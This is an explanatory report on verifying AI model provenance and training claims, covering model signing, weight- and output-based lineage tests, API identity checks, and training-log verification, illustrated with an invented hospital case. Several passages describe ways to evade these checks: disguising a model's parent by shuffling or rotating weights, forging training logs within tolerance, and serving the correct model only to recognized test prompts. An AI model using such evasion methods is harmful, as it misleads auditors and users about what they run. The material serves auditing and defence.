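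Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had called for a faster move (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). From January 1, 2027, new products for US national security systems must support the post-quantum algorithms. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies also support the move, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run much of the infrastructure that model publishers use.

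For model signing, the main technical obstacle is signature size. An ECDSA signature takes about 72 bytes, while one from the strongest version of ML-DSA takes 4,627. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares three prototypes from Red Hat.

| Design | What it protects | Size of the signature file |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | Nothing against a quantum computer | 6.5 KB |
| The log signs with both an old and a new algorithm | Log entries and checkpoints | 16.9 KB |
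| Each certificate also carries a new signature | Certificates | 43.6 KB |
| One new signature covers a batch of certificates | Certificates | 15.1 KB |

Even the largest file is tiny compared with a 14-gigabyte model. The sizes matter more for the log, where the second kind of certificate in the table would increase an entry from 1.7 to 19.3 kilobytes. Batching avoids most of that growth, but every user would need new software.

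Protecting only the log is the easiest change, since it leaves certificates unchanged. Conner notes that an attacker could still forge a certificate, which the log would reveal but not prevent. Detection again depends on someone watching the log. The witnesses need new algorithms too. TrustFabric, a team that develops log software, warns that forged witness signatures could hide a split view, and has added ML-DSA to its software. None of the three prototypes changes the signature on the model itself, which remains only as strong as the signer's own key.

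During the changeover, many releases will probably have both an old and a new signature. An attacker who can forge the old one could delete the new one, so the hospital's policy has to require both. The policy must also specify the accepted algorithms, and the software must not take them from the file it is checking. Trail of Bits gives the example of some software that accepted login tokens because they listed their signature algorithm as "none".

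Post-quantum algorithms could also have weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected. Signing with two algorithms that have different mathematical foundations protects against a failure of either one.

A publisher releasing a model now can sign it with OMS as usual and add a timestamp from an authority that uses ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, if one is available. The publisher should also deposit the manifest's SHA-256 hash with an independent archive. If the signature can no longer be trusted, an auditor can still compare the files with the archived hash.

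## Testing a claimed or hidden parent model from weights and outputs

An auditor who doubts a model's stated parent, or finds none stated, has to look for evidence in the weights or, if those are private, in the model's outputs.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

In January 2026 the Korean company Upstage defended its model Solar Open 100B against a claim that it was a fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that the claim came from Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another Korean company, Sionic AI. Ko had found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale data inside a model.

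Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered on January 2 with a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government. According to Digital Today, Kim showed training logs and checkpoints and called the similarity a statistical illusion. Kim said a company may borrow architectural ideas and still train a model from scratch, but may not reuse another model's weights.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later accepted much of the statistical objection. LayerNorm weights usually stay positive and close together even after training, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. If two unrelated lists both have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, their cosine similarity is about

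*m*² / (*m*² + *s*²)

When *s* is 10% of *m*, this gives 0.99, the figure that Sionic AI's page attributes to the original analysis. When *s* is 18% of *m*, it gives 0.97, close to the figure in the press. Unrelated models could therefore produce either score. Sionic AI concludes that a score of 0.99 can't be interpreted without a baseline from other pairs of models.

This removes the main evidence for the accusation, but it doesn't prove that Upstage trained the model from scratch. The logs and checkpoints, if genuine, are more direct evidence that it did.

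### Comparing the large matrices

The large weight matrices provide better evidence, because their values spread around zero and unrelated matrices have little in common. Bin Adil and Aamir used samples from these matrices to match the 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B to its parent.

Unrelated models don't always have a cosine similarity of zero. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) measured 0.089 between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA and 0.158 between Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, although different teams trained the two models in each pair from scratch.

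Direct comparison also assumes that both models store their neurons in the same order. Each neuron in a layer has a row of incoming weights in one matrix and a column of outgoing weights in another. Anyone can reorder the rows and columns together without changing the model's outputs. Thakur and Khoury reordered the neurons in fine-tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the similarity to their parents measured by direct comparison fell by more than 93%.

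Software can undo the shuffle in three steps:

1. It compares every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other.
2. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. It puts the second model's neurons in the matching order and compares the matrices again.

### Testing whether two models started independently

A similarity score alone does not show how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a test based on the order of the neurons.

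Training starts from random weights, and ordinary training methods treat all the neurons in a layer alike. If two teams train models from separate random starts, neuron 1 in the first model has no particular connection to neuron 1 in the second, so pairing the most similar neurons gives a random order. Fine-tuning changes the neurons but normally leaves them in place, so neuron 1 of a derivative still pairs with neuron 1 of its parent. With only five neurons, a random pairing has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the original order exactly. The Llama-7B design has 11,008 neurons in each of 32 such layers, so chance agreement is very unlikely.

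The software measures how closely the pairing follows the original order in each layer, converts this to a p-value and combines the layers. A p-value of 0.001 means that independently trained models would give a result at least this strong once in 1,000 comparisons. The probability that the models are independent also depends on other evidence, such as whether the suspect's publisher had access to the supposed parent, so the p-value alone doesn't give it.

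Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, an increase of 37.5%. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

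The p-values are exact as long as one of the two models was trained normally, whatever the other publisher did. So Heron, the company behind the base model in the invented case, could test a stranger's model without worrying that the stranger had arranged a false match. The stranger could still avoid a true match by shuffling the neurons.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for that situation. Many language models have two matrices, "gate" and "up", that feed the same neurons, and a shuffle must reorder both in the same way or the model stops working. The software pairs the neurons of the two models using the gate matrices, pairs them again using the up matrices, and checks whether the pairings agree. They should agree for a derivative, however its neurons are ordered, but not for an unrelated model.

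The second test again separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It still worked when the researchers replaced any one of the 32 layers in a fine-tune of Llama 2 with a newly trained layer twice as wide. The test's output isn't an exact p-value, though it behaved like one on the unrelated pairs.

The test also works when the two models have different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning (cutting parts out of) Llama 3.1-8B, and the test showed which of the larger model's layers the smaller model's layers came from. A related comparison of individual matrices found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model of mixed design, shares some matrices with Mistral-7B. An auditor could use this kind of comparison on a model assembled from several parents.

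Neither test shows which model came first. Testing Clinic-7B against Tern-7B would give a tiny p-value because both descend from Heron-7B, although neither is the other's parent.

### A trace that unrelated models share

Thakur and Khoury found another way to deal with shuffled neurons. In most language models, each block adds a correction to the data that passes through it. They multiply the block's outgoing matrix by its incoming matrix:

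*M* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ

Reordering or rescaling the neurons changes both matrices, but the changes cancel out and *M* stays the same, so the software doesn't need to align the neurons.

Training gives *M* an unusually strong diagonal even in independently trained models, so the diagonal alone is a poor fingerprint of shared origin. Thakur and Khoury measured how well it separates related from unrelated pairs using AUROC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one. The diagonal scored 0.417, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

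They therefore subtract the shared part and keep the rest:

*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of *M*'s diagonal entries, *d* is the matrix's width and *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' *R* matrices. The LayerNorm comparison needed the same kind of correction, because in both cases a feature common to most models can be mistaken for evidence of descent.

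The corrected score had an AUROC of 1 on 52 pairs of very small networks and on 45 pairs of GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters. The second set included only three distilled models, which started from fresh weights and learned to imitate another model's outputs. Both distilled and independent models scored near zero.

On full-size models, the score was 0.995 between Llama 2 and its chat version, and 0.336 between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further. Seven unrelated models with a similar design scored almost zero. All seven were below 0.00005 according to the paper's text, but its table lists 0.0004 for one of them.

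The large gap is more persuasive than the formal guarantee. Thakur and Khoury call a model related if it scores higher than every unrelated model in a reference set. With seven reference models, the p-value can be no lower than 1 in 8. A stronger guarantee requires more models of the same design trained independently by different teams, and many designs have hardly any.

### Recovering a whole family tree

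An auditor with a large collection of undocumented models may want to know how all of them are related. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, reconstruct the family tree from the weights in four steps:

1. The software measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models and groups close models into families.
2. Within each family, it looks for pairs close enough to be parent and child. For adapters merged into their base, it uses the rank of the difference between the weights, because a LoRA adapter can add only a matrix of limited rank.
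3. It estimates which model in each pair came first.
4. It chooses the tree that best fits the distances and directions together.

The third step uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. Kurtosis usually rises during general training and falls during fine-tuning. If an auditor found Heron-7B, Clinic-7B and a later fine-tune of Clinic-7B with their names removed, the distances would place Clinic-7B in the middle of the chain, and Heron-7B's higher kurtosis would identify it as the ancestor.

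Horwitz and colleagues built a test collection of more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers. The software recovered 94% of the links among fully fine-tuned models. Among adapters, it recovered 96% when all had the same rank and 100% when the ranks varied. For a mix of adapters and full fine-tunes, the paper reports both 83% and 90%. Accuracy fell to 79% for a five-level tree of 121 models. On five real versions of Stable Diffusion, the software made one mistake, placing version 1.4 below version 1.3 instead of beside it.

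The mistakes in the fully fine-tuned trees came from the direction step. In a legal dispute, such a mistake would make the original developer look like the copier, so dated evidence is a better guide to which model came first. The method also requires as input the number of families and whether each model had general training or fine-tuning. It assumes one parent per model, so it can't properly handle a merge such as Ward-7B.

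The table shows how the weight-based methods coped with common changes. A dash means that the paper's main results give no figure.

| Change to the model | Zhu and colleagues | Thakur and Khoury | Horwitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Related pairs found even after 750 billion more tokens | 0.980 after one pass through the data, 0.336 for CodeLlama | 94% of links correct |
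| Adapter merged into the base | — | 0.998 | 96% to 100% of links correct |
| Parts from several parents | Shared matrices found in StripedHyena | Score falls with the share inherited | Not designed for it |
| Pruning | Source layers of Llama 3.2 found | At least 0.855 with up to 70% of weights removed | 4% less accurate with 90% of weights removed |
| Quantization | — | 0.999 at 8 or 6 bits | Less than 1% less accurate with half the models quantized |

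The scores from Thakur and Khoury are for the small GPT-2 models except where the table names another model.

### Comparing answers

Outsiders can't see the weights of a model that a company offers only through an API (a connection that lets other software send the model questions), but they can compare its answers with those of possible parents. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models. The test then counts how often the first token of the suspect's answer matches that of each other model.

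Suppose a suspect model matches Heron-7B on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 410. If the true match rates were equal, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 percentage points, so the 21-point gap is more than nine standard errors. The suspect has to be significantly closer to Heron-7B than to every control, and the p-value requirement gets stricter with more controls. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005 and the largest below 0.05.

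Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with at most 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derivatives. Results were similar with only 500 prompts when the researchers chose ones on which the known models disagreed. When they named one suspected parent in advance, nearly all positive results were correct.

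With more prompts, the test found more of the true derivatives but also produced more false matches. On the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77% and lowered the share of reported matches that were correct from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test detects small similarities that come from shared training data. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the answers are unusually similar, but not that the similarity comes from descent.

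The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of matches were correct in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other, which had more specialized models. To test whether a medical model descends from Clinic-7B, the auditor should include other medical models among the controls, because otherwise ordinary medical vocabulary may be mistaken for evidence of descent.

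Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared output probabilities. By that measure, CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than the unrelated Amber and first-generation Llama models were.

### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of shared data by testing for the random order of training examples, which is unique to each training run. Models memorize examples seen later in training slightly better than earlier ones, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning.

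The developer of the possible parent takes a sample of its training examples and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. The developer then checks whether the probability tends to rise with the example's position in training. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, so subtracting the probability assigned by an unrelated reference model makes the pattern clearer. There is no reason to expect the probabilities from a model trained independently on the same text to follow this particular order.

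The correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many examples. At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 examples would give an inconclusive p-value of about 0.16, while a million would give one of about 10⁻²³.

The researchers tested 41 fine-tunes of two open families, Pythia and Ai2's OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest Pythia results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, and so had lost much of their parent's usefulness. The test can also work when an API returns only text, since the tester can estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

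It also showed that the Pythia-2.8B model labelled "deduped" followed the order of the standard Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, so that was probably its training data. This may change the interpretation of Li's finding that the sharded files in the standard repository were copies of the deduplicated model. If Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the same weights, the standard repository's shards were correct and the "deduped" repository had the wrong model. Comparing hashes could show that the two repositories' weights were identical, but not which label was wrong.

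Most developers don't publish their training data, let alone its order, so outsiders can rarely run this test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer disclose the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An auditor would want the developer to have deposited a hash of that ordered list before the dispute, because otherwise the developer could search for an order that fits the suspect model.

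The evidence is much weaker when an auditor has only published text and no access to the model that produced it. One version of the test looks for short phrases from the training data. The paper says this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but in its table the median p-value was 0.3 at 640,000 tokens and dropped below 0.05 only at 1.28 million. Another version retrains the last part of the parent on reshuffled data and compares the results. It gave a median p-value of 0.0014 from 640 tokens of an OLMo model's text, but few auditors could afford the retraining. In small-scale trials, it also stopped working after moderate fine-tuning.

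### Checking that an API serves the stated model

A fine-tuned version of a model should pass a test of descent, but it isn't the same model. To check whether an API serves exactly the model its provider names, an auditor needs a test for any difference.

The auditor runs the released weights on a trusted machine and sends the same prompts to this copy and the copy being tested, repeating each prompt several times because the answers vary. Software measures how much the two sets of answers differ, then pools the answers and splits them randomly into two groups many times. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the original sets, the two copies probably don't behave alike.

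Gao, Liang and Guestrin of Stanford University used a test of this kind in 2024 on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's released weights. Quantization, a different chat template or a hidden instruction can each change the answers, so a difference doesn't prove that a provider cheated, and the auditor should first ask the provider about its settings. A provider could also pass the test while serving a different model to customers, by recognizing the test prompts and sending only those to the correct model.

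Llama 4 Maverick shows why such checks matter for published scores. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417, which put Maverick second on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

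The two versions shared a family name and presumably an ancestor, so a test of descent would probably have linked them. An identity test could have told them apart, because the experimental version wrote long replies full of emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, so anyone could run the released weights on the same prompts and see the difference. Published hashes of the tested weights would have made a statistical test unnecessary.

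### Searching thousands of candidates

Suppose the hospital's auditor does not know which model a file descends from and compares it with 10,000 candidates. A test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 100 unrelated models. If the true parent is among the candidates and the test has a 90% chance of detecting it, a flagged model has only about a 1 in 110 chance of being the parent.

To keep the chance of any false match across 10,000 comparisons below 5%, the auditor needs a p-value below 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, for each comparison. The neuron-order test of Zhu and colleagues can reach this easily. The reference-set method of Thakur and Khoury would need about 200,000 independent models to do so. At p-values this small, and especially at values like 10⁻³⁰⁰, a false match is more likely to come from a mistake such as comparing the wrong file than from chance.

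A false match can occur by chance even in a short series of tests. Zhu and colleagues compared two OLMo models from different random starts at four points in training. Their second test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027, and the last would have counted as a match under the usual 5% rule.

A strict threshold rules out unrelated models but not relatives. A file descended from a Qwen model may match thousands of other Qwen derivatives, all of them genuine relatives. To find the actual parent, the auditor has to look for the model whose weights are closest to the file's, and check release dates and any parents that uploaders declared.

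### Models that learned from another model's answers

Distillation trains one model (the "student") to imitate the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The student can start from random weights, so it may inherit the teacher's behaviour but none of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher. In Thakur and Khoury's trials, distillation made students agree with their teacher more often, but the students' average lineage score was only 0.002.

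A weight comparison can therefore clear a company of copying weights without showing whether it trained on answers from another company's model. Tests that compare answers may mistake a student for a fine-tune, because a student can closely resemble its teacher. The training-order test may not distinguish the two either, because a student that learned from the parent's answers isn't fully independent of the parent's training run.

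Several of the biggest disputes of 2026 are about distillation. In February, Anthropic alleged that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In July, a White House official accused another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of copying Anthropic's leading model for its own model, Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier*). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

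Outsiders can't resolve these disputes by comparing weights, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models private. Even a comparison by the companies wouldn't detect a student that started from fresh weights. The most useful evidence would be account records that show who collected the answers, together with the accused developer's training data, because the records alone can't show that a particular model trained on those answers. Technical innovations don't rule out distillation, since a developer can do both.

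### How far disguise defeats the tests

Some publishers have a reason to hide a model's parent. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Other publishers may want to avoid the parent's licence terms or take credit for training the model from scratch.

Simple rearrangements of the weights don't reduce a model's quality. They can defeat direct comparison and the exact version of the neuron-order test, but the tests that allow for reordering still worked after the rearrangements that researchers tried. Thakur and Khoury also trained small networks to lower their lineage score. The networks became 1.5% worse at their task when the score fell to the detection threshold, and 12% worse when it was reliably below the threshold. These figures may not apply to large language models.

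Rotating the data that flows between a model's blocks defeats Thakur and Khoury's score. Some quantization programs already do this without changing the model's answers, by first moving the scales in its normalization layers into neighbouring matrices. A quantized copy could therefore look unrelated to its parent even if nobody meant to hide the link. Thakur and Khoury understate this risk when they argue that the scales would make the rotation break most current models.

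Output tests are less certain when a publisher knows about them and tries to evade them. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the publisher isn't trying to evade detection, and acknowledge that deliberate changes to the model's answers could weaken the result. With enough further training, any derivative could in principle lose its resemblance to the parent, though at some point this costs nearly as much as training a new model.

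A clear match is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure to find one. If the file in the invented case matches Heron-7B in a well-calibrated weight test, the auditor can be confident that the two share weights. If it doesn't match, the auditor can say only that the test found no relationship.

### Watermarks and planted fingerprints

A developer can make a model easier to recognize by planting a mark before release. One method trains the model to give a particular reply to a secret random string. If a suspect model gives the same reply to that string, it probably descends from the marked model. The developer can run this test through an API, without the suspect model's weights.

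The developer needs proof that the mark came first, because someone could later train the same reply into an unrelated model and claim it as a descendant. A timestamped hash of the secret string and reply, deposited before release, would provide this proof. It is also best to use each secret only once, since a publisher who learns it can train the model to stop responding to it.

These marks can't help with models that are already public, and they may not last. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of watermarks for image classifiers, which found none that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning a language model often destroys its watermark. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't a descendant.

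Another kind of watermark is a statistical pattern in the text, such as a slight preference for certain words. The software usually adds it as the model generates text, so anyone who runs open weights can switch it off. But a student model trained on watermarked answers can learn to reproduce the pattern, as Zhu and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. This could give the owner of a private model some evidence of distillation, which weight tests can't provide. The earlier work also found that further fine-tuning weakens the learned pattern, so a student's developer might remove it without knowing it was there.

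## Checking that the stated data and training run produced a checkpoint

In the invented case, comparing weights can show that Clinic-7B descends from Heron-7B, but not which patient letters the university lab used to train it. Suppose the lab's signed record lists only letters from patients who consented, but the training run also included 300 letters from patients who had refused. The signature would still be valid, the file hashes would match and the weights would fit the stated parent, so an auditor would have to connect the weights to the data to expose the false record.

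The obvious test is to repeat the training with the stated data and compare the results, but this takes as much computation as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The results also rarely match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run by examining only a small part of it, without mistaking rounding differences for fraud.

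### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a log during training. It contains the weights at regular intervals, the items in each batch, a hash of each batch's data, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the log for the auditor, signs it and has it timestamped, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have trained the model first. The auditor then checks it in three steps:

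1. The auditor examines the starting weights. If the developer claims a random start, a statistical test checks that the weights look random. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.
2. The auditor loads one of the saved checkpoints and repeats the next stretch of training with the logged data.
3. The auditor measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next checkpoint in the log, and accepts the stretch if the distance is below a set tolerance.

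Jia and colleagues measured how far faithful repeats of the same training drift apart, using a small image classifier, ResNet-20. They expressed the drift as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave 0.001. Repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps gave 0.955, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Software settings that force repeatable arithmetic reduced the full-run figure to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

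An auditor therefore has to check short stretches of training. For these classifiers, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data was frequent enough, and many developers already save them that often.

### Why the tolerance is the weak point

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon described fakes that took less. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found attacks that needed even less computation and worked in a wider range of settings. Their team included all seven designers of proof-of-learning.

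The tolerance has to be large enough to accept the rounding differences in genuine logs, so a forger can try to keep every false step within it. A smaller tolerance catches more forgeries but also rejects more genuine logs. Fang and colleagues explain that nobody can yet choose the best tolerance, because nobody has a precise model of how rounding differences affect training.

They also criticize how the auditor chooses what to check. To save effort, the original method repeats only the training steps that changed the weights most, so a forger who knows the rule can influence which steps the auditor checks. Choosing steps at random after the developer has handed over the log would avoid this. More fundamentally, nobody has proved that a person who already has the final weights can't invent a plausible history for them with little computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024)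 still listed a robust version of the method as future work.

Proof-of-learning is also meant only to stop a thief from claiming a model without doing the computation needed to train it, which is less than an auditor needs. A developer who wants to hide forbidden data has already trained the model and may be willing to use as much computation again to produce a false log.

### How many steps to check

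Suppose a share *f* of the steps in a log is false, and the auditor repeats *k* steps chosen at random. If the auditor recognizes every false step that comes up, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of the training steps are false, checking 100 steps at random has about a 63% chance of catching at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 checks. These numbers are the same for a run of 100,000 steps as for one of 10 million, so sampling is an efficient way to find widespread fraud in a long run.

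Repeating a random sample of training steps is a poor way to find a single altered one. The Pythia models were each trained for 143,000 steps, so a sample of 100 would have a 0.07% chance of including the altered step. For a 50% chance, the auditor would have to repeat half the run.

The chance of detecting the lab's 300 forbidden letters depends on how they were distributed across training steps. Suppose the lab fine-tuned Clinic-7B for 3,000 steps with 128 letters in each. If it spread the forbidden letters over 300 steps, 10% of the steps are false, and checking 100 steps at random will almost certainly find one. If it packed them into three steps, the chance falls to about 10%.

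Both figures assume that the auditor notices every false step, but some false steps may change the weights by less than the tolerance. One extra letter in a batch of 128, for example, changes them only slightly. If the auditor noticed only half of the false steps, the 63% in the first example would fall to 39%.

### Testing what a model has just read

Choi and colleagues looked for a check that is cheap enough to apply to every stretch of training. Theirs relies on the fact that a language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For an item *d* and weights *W*, they define memorization as

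*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and held-out text is similar text that the developer kept out of training. If the log is accurate, *M* for each stretch of data should jump at the first checkpoint after that stretch.

The experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint saved every 1,000, and three published Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The jump was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. Measuring the jump on 1% of the data and running the other new checks takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training run. The table shows the test's results on four kinds of false log.

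| What the developer did | What the memorization test shows |
|---|---|
| Joined the logs of two different runs | The model has no memory of the data listed before the join |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The jump is missing for those stretches |
| Left out some of the declared data | Too many declared items look unread |
| Added undeclared data | Nothing unusual |

The test also gives an upper limit on how much declared data the developer left out. The auditor finds the jump in *M* that 10% of the held-out items fall below. If 2% of the declared items fall below the same value, the developer left out at most about 20% (2/10) of the declared items. In the GPT-2 experiments, the test could distinguish a complete stretch from one with only 5% of its data missing.

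The last row of the table describes what the lab did with the 300 letters. The test can't measure memorization of items the auditor doesn't know about. Repeating the affected stretch of training did reveal additions in the experiments, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added in a few stretches would go undetected. They say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. In the invented case, the clinic still holds the refused letters, so the auditor could measure the model's memorization of them directly. All 300 together might give a clear signal even if a single letter wouldn't.

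Choi and colleagues also make it harder to swap in a different dataset after training. The developer calculates the random seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the data items and *r* is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the order of the data and, if training starts from scratch, the starting weights. Changing one character in one item produces a completely different order. If the lab trained on all the letters and later claimed to have used only the permitted ones, the claimed dataset would give an order that doesn't fit the pattern of memorization.

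The developer has to do this before training starts. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training.

### Making a rerun match exactly

If a rerun gave identical weights, the auditor could compare hashes and would not need the tolerance. Reruns differ mainly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different types of GPU split up large sums differently, and the small rounding differences grow over thousands of training steps.

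*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a two-stage method for removing the differences. The developer calculates each layer's results with 64 bits and rounds them to 32, which usually discards the digits that differ between GPUs. Occasionally a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down, so the developer records the rounding direction for values near a midpoint, and the auditor's software copies it where necessary.

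With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual. The auditor's software had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

The developer can't predict which values those will be, so the log has to cover far more. For GPT-2, the log took 18 to 20 megabytes per step after compression. That is less than 1% of the 2.78 gigabytes needed to save the model at every step, but each step processed only 512 tokens. The log grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so at Pythia's 2 million tokens per step, the log for even this small model would take about 74 gigabytes per step, or 10 petabytes for 143,000 steps. The method is therefore practical for modest fine-tuning runs, but not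 yet for training large models from scratch.

Exact matches also make disputes easier to settle. The developer and the auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, then compare the roots. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint that doesn't match, which takes at most 18 comparisons for 143,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. This makes the result of the audit more certain, but the auditor still has to repeat the whole run first.

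### Training Witnesses

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, described a system that does the checking while the model trains. A program on the developer's machine writes a signed chain of records, one for each step:

1. Before the step, the program records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
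3. It calculates a random number from the record and uses it to decide whether to check the step. The developer has already committed to the result by then, so it is too late to cheat only on unchecked steps.
4. If the step is chosen, the program repeats it and compares the results. At the recommended setting, this happens for 1% of steps.

The auditor reads the finished chain, called a certificate, and doesn't have to repeat any training. Each check runs on the developer's own hardware, so rounding differences between GPU types don't arise.

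The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the smaller result, called a sketch, because hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow. Changing weights in a row always alters the sketch if the number changed is no more than the number of columns in the narrow matrix. The sketch can miss larger changes, so each check also compares one weight chosen at random, which is more likely to find a change that affects many weights.

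For the data, the program hashes every sequence of a fixed number of tokens. Anyone with a text at least that long can calculate the same hashes and look them up in the certificate. If the hashes are there, the text was probably in the training data. If they are missing and the certificate is sound, the training run didn't use that exact text, though it may have used a paraphrase, which would have different hashes. The methods of Jia and Choi don't offer this kind of search. The clinic could use it to check that none of the refused letters went into Clinic-7B, and test developers could check that a model hadn't trained on their questions.

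The system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with 2.02 billion parameters. In tests that spread smaller amounts of false data evenly over the run, it detected nearly every attempt that was, by published estimates, large enough to poison a model. Unlike the method of Choi and colleagues, it reliably found added data.

It, too, is likely to miss a small number of false steps. If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, 100 false steps have a 63% chance of discovery, but a single one has only a 1% chance. Liu and Sharma cite research that found the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models grow, so an attacker may not need many false steps. They argue that a cheater would have to repeat the full training run about 100 times to get past the checks. By their formula, that is true for a run with about 460 false steps,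 but a run with one would usually pass on the first attempt.

The sketch's mathematical guarantee is also weak in the worst case. If an attacker alters just enough weights in one row to leave the sketch unchanged, comparing one randomly chosen weight out of 2 billion will almost certainly miss the change. The practical evidence is better. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its sketch, but every version they report could be detected from the sketch.

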